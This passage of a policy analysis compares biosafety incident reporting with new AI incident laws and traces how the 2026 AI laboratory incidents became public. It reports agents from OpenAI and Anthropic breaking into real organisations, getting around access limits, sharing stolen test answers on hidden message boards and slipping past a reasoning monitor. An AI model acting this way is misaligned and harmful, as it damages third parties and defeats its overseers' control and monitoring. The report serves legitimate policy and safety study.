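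The report on 2025 does not seem to have appeared. CDC's list still ended with 2024 in July 2026, and there was no sign of a newer report by early October. This is not yet unusual, since FSAP published four of the nine reliably dated reports later in the year than early October. But an accident from the first week of January 2025 would still be missing from the published totals 21 months later. The possible exposure in Montana also dates from 2025 and involved a virus that is a select agent, so if the laboratory reported a release, readers of two newsletters learned about it before FSAP included it in a published total.

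Congress gets its version before the public does. The report to Congress on 2019 is dated 6 July 2020, and FSAP released the public report 11 weeks later. The public can also request the reports to Congress, and Judicial Watch obtained several of them this way. However, the congressional version is not necessarily reliable, since FSAP never corrected what it had told Congress about the Louisiana fine.

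### Would the 2014 influenza accident count?

In a yearly total, CDC's 2014 anthrax accident would count as a release, because people handled material outside high containment without the right protection. CDC's influenza mix-up that year would not, because the virus stayed at the right containment level and nobody is known to have been exposed.

HHS's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2014), the regulations in force at the time, cover transfers in one section and reports of theft, loss or release in another. The mix-up broke the rules on transfers. It was not a theft, because nobody took the virus deliberately, and the closest thing to a loss was the unaccounted-for sample meant for St. Jude Children's Research Hospital. A reader who relied on the total for releases would probably have missed the mix-up entirely.

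Such an event might also appear in the annual report among the 14 matters that FSAP referred to the FBI in 2024. Two of them concerned select agents found outside registered rooms or missing from the inventory. Either could have been a mix-up like the one in 2014 or an old vial at the back of a freezer, but FSAP gives no further details. The report's count of transfers doesn't help, because it covers only those FSAP approved, 231 that year.

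The pending rules would probably cover the influenza accident in two ways. CDC's proposed definition of release includes an incident that exposes animals to a select agent, as happened to the chickens in Georgia. CDC has also proposed a new category, discovery, for a select agent that a laboratory did not know it had. The poultry laboratory's finding fits this category well, as do the smallpox vials at NIH.

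In September 2026, CDC proposed that laboratories report discoveries on a new Form 6 instead of Form 3, and invited comments until 9 November, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by Learn Laws, a company that sells compliance training. The summary mentions at least 100 discoveries since 2003 at institutions that were not registered to hold the agent. These often happened because a researcher had left and nobody had taken charge of the samples. FSAP's totals for 2024 did not list such discoveries separately. A separate form would make them easier to count, but FSAP would still have to decide to publish the number.

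### The Chicago plague death

Every total depends on a definition, as does the broadest safety claim made by the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). FSAP states that since 2003 there have been no deaths among laboratory workers, and no reported illness or death in the general public, due to work with select agents in regulated laboratories. Yet a University of Chicago scientist died in 2009 after catching plague in his laboratory. The plague bacterium is a select agent, and FSAP places it in Tier 1, the group with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse.

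The two statements are consistent because the scientist was working with an attenuated strain, one that had lost much of its ability to cause disease. FSAP can exclude such strains from the rules, and an excluded strain is not legally a select agent. Laboratories can apply for an exclusion, and FSAP posts its approvals online so that others can use the same strain. In 2024 FSAP refused the only new request it received for an attenuated strain, which was of African swine fever virus.

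The claim is therefore defensible as worded, but it covers less than most readers would assume. Laboratories do not have to file Form 3 for an infection with an excluded strain, so a yearly total of releases would also omit the Chicago death. The claim does not cover the San Francisco researcher who died of a meningococcal infection in 2012, because the bacterium is not on the list. Shortening FSAP's sentence to "no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003" would make it false, because at least two have died.

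Excluding weakened strains is generally sensible, because strict rules for low-risk work would take time and money that laboratories could spend on more dangerous agents. But it also means the official record has the least information about work that people expect to be harmless.

FSAP's sentence leaves out illness among laboratory workers, such as the Boston and Texas A&M infections. FSAP also says that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no outbreaks of animal or plant disease. It presumably doesn't count the infected cow in Louisiana or the infected monkeys at the Tulane primate centre as outbreaks.

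## Confidential reporting: the arguments, and the AI laws that use it

FSAP publishes so little about individual accidents because Congress exempted laboratories' accident reports from the Freedom of Information Act in 2002. California, New York and Illinois now treat AI incidents similarly. They require companies that train the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to a state agency, and they exempt those reports from public records requests.

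The case for confidentiality rests on three claims: staff report more when nobody will expose them, regulators learn more when they receive more reports, and naming a laboratory helps thieves or attackers. The second claim depends on the first, which has the weakest evidence of the three.

### Does secrecy make people report?

Fear keeps some people from reporting, as the inspector general's survey and Manheim's both suggested. But a worker's employer will learn of her report whether or not a newspaper can, so keeping it from the public protects her very little. Confidentiality mainly protects the institution, which then has to decide whether to tell the regulator.

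Confidentiality has not reliably led labs to report accidents to the regulator. The 2002 confidentiality rule already covered select agent reports when Texas A&M kept quiet about an infection for a year, and when news of CDC's influenza mix-up took 47 days to reach the regulator. The rule also can't explain the tenfold rise in reports to FSAP, because it was in force throughout that rise.

Institutions also report under a more open system. NIH received 644 reports between 2010 and 2014, even though journalists could request them. It might have received more if it had promised confidentiality, but nobody has tested this. NIH's plan to make institutions post every report online won't cleanly show how openness affects reporting either, because it would also widen the duty to report.

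A regulator can protect those who report without hiding what they reported. The European Commission holds that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious AI incident, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. The guide leaves open whether this principle will hold in practice.

AI companies have another reason to stay quiet. When disclosure is voluntary, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that don't, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) pointed out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. Confidentiality would remove that disadvantage, but so would requiring every company to publish its incidents.

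### What regulators do with the reports

More reports should help a regulator spot a pattern, but they are useful only if the regulator acts on them or shares them. Federal investigators sent Dugway a letter of violation over its 2007 anthrax shipment, but Dugway kept shipping live spores until 2015. Other laboratories could not easily learn from the chikungunya infection at Washington University because the report stayed in NIH's files.

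Arnold and Llerena feared that AI incident reports would end up in the same position. They argued that if a report stays inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. They wanted states to share reports with governors, legislatures and the federal government. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

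Sharing reports only among officials excludes outsiders who could help. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, academics and employees of rival companies examined the published facts and asked how hard the test environment had been to escape and whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating. Arnold and Llerena called outside experts "invaluable" in analysing the breach and noted that most of them worked outside government. They still favoured keeping much of what companies report confidential, mainly to protect intellectual property. Their proposal would give officials far more information than they have now, but outsiders would see only what the government chose to release.

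### Names, thieves and attackers

Keeping a laboratory's name secret makes most sense when the laboratory holds something worth stealing and has a known weakness, such as a faulty lock. There is less reason for secrecy once the laboratory has fixed the lock or destroyed the samples. Reporters have published the names of more than 200 high-containment laboratories, so a thief could find one without an accident report.

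The argument works differently for AI because everyone knows which companies train the most powerful models, so an attacker learns nothing new from a company's name. Technical details could help an attacker, though. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing a full description before a fix was available would have shown others how to do the same. But other companies may run the same software, and they remain exposed if nobody tells them about the flaw. Arnold and Llerena wanted governments to be able to warn them.

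Redaction could address much of this concern, and the state laws already use it for other documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish redacted versions of outside audits within 30 days of receiving them.

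Illinois therefore treats a redacted audit as safe to publish but withholds incident reports entirely. The best defence of that difference is probably the candour argument, that a company would write less frankly about an incident if it expected publication, but the evidence for that is thin.

### Aviation keeps near misses private and accidents public

American aviation has the best-known system of protected reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report a mistake or near miss to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then adds some of the reports to a public database.

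People who report also get some protection from punishment. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, although it may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings, including the airline and flight number.

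The database's first-hand accounts of near misses tell readers much more than a yearly total would. They can't show how often near misses happen, since people choose whether to report. The system also works partly because thousands of crews make similar flights, so a report is hard to trace to one crew. A first-hand account of a model escaping from a test would be much harder to make anonymous, because only a handful of companies could have written it.

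Laboratories and AI companies could still copy the distinction between near misses and accidents. FSAP does not make this distinction, and its secrecy rule covers a confirmed infection as fully as a torn glove.

### Canada's yearly analyses

Canada requires reports from a much wider range of laboratories than FSAP does. Any facility licensed to work with pathogens of risk group 2 or above must report exposures to the Public Health Agency of Canada without delay. The agency's reporting system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, began in December 2015. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* called the system's scope the most comprehensive among developed countries and noted that FSAP covers only a list of especially dangerous agents.

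Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, analysed the 185 reports that the agency received in 2024. Of these, 102 concerned exposures, 67 incidents without exposure and 16 other events. The agency later ruled out 31 of the exposures, in some cases because the law did not cover them. The remaining 71 affected 132 people and included one confirmed and two suspected infections.

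The published analysis breaks these 71 exposures down by pathogen, type of employer, activity and cause. Problems with procedures were the most common type of event, followed by injuries from needles and other sharp objects. From the written descriptions, the researchers also found that exposures often happened when staff opened culture plates on an open bench without knowing that the plates held a dangerous microbe. A safety officer can use that finding, and FSAP's annual report for 2024 contains no comparable finding about its 273 releases.

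Tran and colleagues also published the time from each incident to the report, a figure that combines the detection lag and the reporting lag.

| Year | Median delay, days | A quarter took at least this long, days | Longest delay, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16 | 43.5 | 456 |
| 2017 | 7 | 18.5 | 137 |
| 2018 | 6 | 21 | 2,062 |
| 2019 | 6 | 13 | 1,984 |
| 2020 | 5 | 13.5 | 1,176 |
| 2021 | 6 | 16 | 868 |
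| 2022 | 6 | 8 | 552 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 453 |
| 2024 | 5 | 9 | 57 |

The typical delay is short and has changed little since 2017. By the same measure, the delay for CDC's influenza mix-up was 173 days, about three times the longest Canadian delay for 2024. But the mix-up is not known to have exposed anyone, so Canada would probably have classed it as an incident without exposure, and the table leaves those out.

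The steady fall since 2018 in the longest delay may partly result from how the researchers collected and dated the reports. They extracted the 2024 data on 10 January 2025. If they sorted incidents by the year they happened, a 2024 accident that came to light in 2026 could not appear in the table, whereas a 2018 accident had six years to come to light. When a report gave no incident date, they used the submission date, which presumably made the delay zero.

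It is harder to tell how openly Canadian laboratories report incidents. Confirmed exposures rose from 40 in 2022 to 71 in 2024, and Tran and colleagues thought greater familiarity with the reporting process might explain part of the increase. They accepted that some incidents might go unreported but could not estimate how many.

Private companies held 523 of the 1,052 licences but reported only six of the 71 exposures. Those six affected 24 people, an average of four per exposure, which was the highest of any sector. The researchers suggested that more people may have been working on the task or standing nearby. Companies might also be leaving smaller incidents unreported, which would explain both the low count and the high average, but the published data aren't enough to tell.

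Laboratories can also report incidents that the law does not cover, such as an exposure to a patient's unprocessed blood. The Public Health Agency of Canada has accepted these reports since November 2021, and its *Voluntary Incident Reporting* counts 213 of them. Some laboratories are evidently willing to report without a legal duty, although 213 is a small number for a whole country over several years.

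Canada therefore combines a broad duty to report with useful public detail about causes, but readers cannot identify individual events from its analysis. They can learn that the confirmed infection of 2024 involved *Staphylococcus aureus* and a hospital laboratory, but not which hospital. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Exposure, non-exposure and other reporting data from licensed facilities in Canada*, the agency also releases datasets drawn from the notifications and follow-up reports. The analysis was slow to appear. It was published in December 2025, 11 to 23 months after the incidents it covers, while FSAP took 8 to 20 months for the same year.

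### What the AI laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
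- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

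A company whose model weights are stolen must therefore report the theft as an unauthorised access incident only if someone is hurt, whereas a pathogen laboratory must report a vial of anthrax that goes missing even briefly.

The EU's rules for the largest models come from its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign. Signatories report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they have two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists further triggers, including serious harm to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment. For infrastructure disruptions, a reasonable suspicion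 that the model was the cause is enough to require a report.

The longest EU deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Because the Code is not a statute, it can't exempt these reports from the EU's general rules on access to documents.

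| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Records requests | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
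| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Exempt | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office | General EU rules apply | No duty in the Code |

Each of the state laws requires an agency to send the yearly summary to the governor and the legislature. None expressly requires the agency to publish it, but documents sent to them usually become public.

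All three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that made the state's law final, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois held its signing ceremony on 6 July, Capitol News Illinois reported. Most of the Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits follow in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

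On 10 November 2026, New York's new office, DIGIT, opened a portal to receive reports, and the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

A proposed successor would charge those amounts for every day of a violation, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Daily fines would give a company a strong reason to report on time. But they could discourage a company that was already a month late from reporting at all, since its report would expose it to fines of up to $30 million.

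### California's secrecy compared with FSAP's

The reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts three kinds of document from California's Public Records Act: incident reports, companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and certain reports by employees who raise concerns. Both developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

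This secrecy could be harder to get around than FSAP's. Journalists got around FSAP's by asking state universities and NIH for their files, but AI developers are private companies whose files journalists have no right to see. California may pass a report to the federal government, where someone could request it under federal law, but the company could then argue that it contains confidential business information.

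Employees remain a possible source of information. SB 53 forbids developers to stop certain employees from reporting serious safety concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but the list does not include journalists.

Like FSAP, California will use aggregate reporting. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce reports with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not specify whether these must include the number of incidents, their causes or the proportion that involved internal use, although each individual incident report must state whether this was involved.

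FSAP can publish a total of 282 reports without much risk of identifying anyone. Far fewer companies will report to California, so readers could probably guess the developer if the state described a single incident in any detail. Officials may therefore remove more detail than FSAP does. SB 53 also bars them from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

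The summary could also leave out incidents that companies reported only to the federal government. California may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule does not require a copy to go to the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act, avoids this problem by requiring companies that use the federal route to send the state a copy at the same time.

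A zero in California's first summary could mean that no developer had any incident, or that several had incidents outside the four categories. FSAP's zero for thefts is more informative because a laboratory has to report a theft whether or not anyone is hurt.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The Hugging Face breach shows how much can fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena concluded that, under this definition, OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the other two define the term in the same way.

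Nobody had died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That left only the category for deceptive models, which has several conditions that must all be met.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have used deception against OpenAI, since the models got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means to finish the task, and the public account did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about testing was easier to meet, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack computer systems in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company.

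They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make a future disaster worse, and a break-in that caused limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of mass casualties.

SB 53 offers some support for the opposite view. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's control. The breach seems to have involved both, though on a far smaller scale than the law describes. California could argue that the breach demonstrated a greater risk of a large attack, and OpenAI could reply that the breach showed only the hacking ability the test was meant to measure. Arnold and Llerena seem right that the duty was unclear, but the case for reporting is a little stronger than they allowed.

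California would have learned little from a report in any case. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. OpenAI could have complied without explaining how it detected the breach or how long that took. Its voluntary public summary didn't explain either point, but it let everyone identify the event.

Arnold and Llerena proposed wider triggers for reporting. A company would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would require a report, but events involving neither could also qualify. To limit the burden, companies could cover less urgent events in periodic reports, or send a brief notice first and the details later.

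### The same gap as in 2014

A gap in a definition also helped stall CDC's influenza report in 2014, when the team lead decided that the mix-up was not a release. In both cases, the definition focused on harm or exposure, so it fitted poorly with an event that mattered mainly as a warning. The influenza mix-up showed that CDC's checks could miss a deadly virus in a culture, and the breach showed that OpenAI's models could get out of a closed test. People at each organisation also had to settle a legal question before sharing the facts that outsiders needed to judge it.

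The gap in the AI laws is wider. CDC had also broken a separate rule on transfers, and its report eventually reached the regulator. An AI company that reads SB 53 correctly might never have to report an event like the Hugging Face breach.

New York and Illinois have fixed a smaller part of the problem. Their 72-hour reporting deadlines run from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it can't wait for certainty. But the start still depends on how the law defines such an incident. CDC's team lead, who had the important facts on the first day, would have missed a 72-hour deadline too.

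Federal officials took ten years after the influenza accident to propose a broader definition of release, and they still have not adopted it. New York may be able to move faster because its law lets DIGIT write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could therefore ask companies for more than the brief description the statute requires, and make them publish some of it. It is less clear whether DIGIT could also require reports of events outside the law's four categories, because its rules have to implement that law.

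## How AI laboratory incidents of 2026 became public

OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face breach, as Arnold and Llerena concluded, but the public learned of it within a week because the victim noticed. Most of the other AI laboratory incidents of 2026 took months to become public, and they often came out because somebody started looking for incidents after that breach.

AI companies have no equivalent of FSAP that receives all such reports, so "reported" in the table means the day someone told an affected organisation or a public authority. The figures in brackets are days since the previous date, given as ranges where only the month is known. A dash marks a missing date.

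| Incident | Began | Recognised | Reported | First public account | Disclosure lag, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10 July | By 16 July | By 16 July | 16 July | 6 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (3) | 30 July (3) | 91–120 |
| UK government test of Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25 July | – | – | 4 August | 10 |
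| OpenAI agents' internal message board | 12 May | Late May | – | 5 August | 85 |
| Meta's case | – | – | – | 5 August | – |
| OpenAI agents post on a German-language wiki | 24 May | – | – | 4 September | 103 |
| Fourth Anthropic breach | January | August (182–242) | – | 9 September | 221–251 |
| Google's test | May | – | – | About 19 September | 111–141 |
| Agents misuse urlquery.net | 6 March | – | – | 23 September | 201 |
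| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August (54) | 10 September (30) | 24 September (14) | 98 |

The median lag in the last column is about 100 days. Every dated incident began in 2026, so no lag could be longer than about nine months. If an incident from this spring stays hidden until 2028, its lag will be much longer than those listed here.

### Hugging Face noticed first

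*Deviant Machines*, a study of the year's incidents by Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) of Georgetown University, dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 10–12 July. Other accounts differ by a day or so. Hugging Face's security software linked the first signs into a single attack but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team. The company later contained the intrusion, told law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. It did not yet know whose model was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

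OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had separately noticed unusual activity, but did not say when. The company connected that activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This account comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. The public could learn of the break-in six days after it began, but could not learn that OpenAI's models were behind it until the eleventh day.

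OpenAI's request suggests that it would have contacted Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had missed the attack. We can't tell whether OpenAI would also have told the public.

OpenAI released more details over the next five weeks. On 28 July, it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. On 5 August, it told the Black Hat security conference about a message board that the agents had set up among themselves, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The full technical report, published on 26 August, showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

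The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a team inside OpenAI noticed problematic behaviour in late May and passed this on, but the company did not respond adequately. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board, but the agents had it running again by 8 July. As in CDC's influenza laboratory, some staff knew about the problem weeks before the organisation dealt with it.

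Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they used free access to its models that they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period for them to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own inquiry were out of scope. The public account of the May warnings therefore depends on what OpenAI chose to report.

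### Ninety-eight days for the Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation. A website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent gained access anyway, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached patients' records.

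The Australian government's systems did not detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, during a review of its agents' past activity begun after the Hugging Face breach. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI sent the notice by email to a public mailbox where researchers usually report security flaws. Services Australia informed the country's signals intelligence agency five days later.

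Albanese made the breach public at a press conference in New York. SBS News published *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) late on 23 September UTC (24 September in Australia).

Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking far too long to tell the government, and press reports gave the delay as 84 days. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 of those days. The other 30 are harder to excuse, since the company knew that its agent had entered a government system. It may have needed time to work out what the agent had done, but a short warning in August would not have required a finished investigation. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI has said that its review of petabytes of logs will take months and that it has been notifying dozens of third parties. Anthropic, by comparison, took three days after finding its own breaches to notify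 the organisations it could reach.

The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor", and the portal held aggregate statistics on an old system that the government now wants to replace. OpenAI had known about the breach for 15 days when it published its long report on Hugging Face, and the Australian public learned of the Medicare breach four weeks after that. If the government had also kept quiet, it is unclear who would have told the public.

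### Anthropic's searches of its own records

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found its breaches by reviewing its own security tests. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the review, which began on 23 July. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

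In each incident, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and wrongly believed that the test was cut off from the internet. The models attacked real organisations. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

Two of the three victims had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. In another incident, the Claude Mythos 5 model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. An outside system had therefore detected part of the attack months before the incident became public, but apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic.

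The delay arose almost entirely because Anthropic had not searched its records. Once it did, it found the three incidents in about a day and published them six days later. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and the outside firm that built the tests could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. As with CDC's anthrax extracts, the cause was ignorance rather than concealment, but Anthropic had kept a complete record of each attack.

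Anthropic confirmed in its later assessment of the incidents that the first scan had missed a fourth breach. To publish quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent to search the files, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found those tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. One contained a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, between 221 and 251 days after it happened.

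The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

This is much better evidence than the July scan, though it has limits. Finding four cases again is a fairly easy test when the searchers already know what they look like, and the conclusion does not rule out milder incidents. Anthropic also tested whether some newer monitoring tools, which look for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, would have caught the breaches. They would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. The large scan did find that attack, but it might miss an unknown case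 that is less obvious.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, partly because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this, despite strong evidence against it, and that its July claims had been too strong. It attributed both mistakes, the missed breach and the overconfident explanation, to wanting to publish quickly. A disclosure made within a week of discovery is valuable, but some of it is likely to change.

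### The UK government, Meta and Google

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, deliberately giving the models internet access. In 10 of the runs, models built by Anthropic and OpenAI took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. To the best of AISI's knowledge, none of these actions caused harm (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*). AISI published its report on 4 August (Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*), ten days after the tests began.

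AISI is unusual in reporting its total number of runs as well as how many went wrong. Anthropic's July figures also give a rate, six harmful runs in 141,006, but the search behind that count had missed a case. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI's models had internet access by design and most of Anthropic's runs probably never reached the internet.

Meta's case became public on 5 August. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky*, in the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Bulletin, grouped it with the other two companies' breaches. Without a date for the event, the delay before disclosure is unknown. The article also raised the question of whether a company renting one of these models would notice an escape, if AI companies and AISI needed days to do so. Anthropic took far longer than days to notice its earliest breach.

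Google reportedly confirmed around 19 September that it had an incident during a test in May. If so, the incident went undisclosed for between 111 and 141 days, until a press report prompted Google to confirm it. The evidence on both companies is much thinner than the evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic, and too thin to compare how open the four companies are.

### What outsiders found on the open web

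On 4 September, a group of outside researchers published about 18,000 posts that OpenAI agents had written on an old, public German-language wiki between 24 May and 22 June. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports that the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to a timed test. The wiki's moderators had deleted some of the posts, so they probably noticed the agents first, though they may not have known what they were dealing with.

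The researchers believe that OpenAI's staff also discovered the posts, because the activity collapsed a day later. Their evidence is indirect, since they could see the wiki but not OpenAI's internal records. If they are right, OpenAI kept quiet for about two and a half months. Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* relayed a report that OpenAI had known for weeks and chosen not to tell the public.

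The wiki posts were also much less serious than a break-in. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) noted that such activity did not amount to hacking. A company might reasonably decide not to announce publicly that its agents had cheated on a test, although the wiki's owners would presumably have wanted to know.

Within hours of publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had used his own AI agent to search for names and phrases that OpenAI's agents often used, and had found further sites. He belonged to an online group called Swarmchasers, which said by 10 September that it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

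The largest addition came on 23 September, when the research laboratory Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined public records from urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security problems, and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The agents also tried and failed to hack three providers of public data in May and June. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to the groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

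This dataset moved the start of the known activity back from May to at least 6 March, with weaker evidence of activity from November 2025. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the new date as two months before any disclosed incident. That is true only of the OpenAI-linked events, because Anthropic had disclosed its January breach two weeks before Transluce published.

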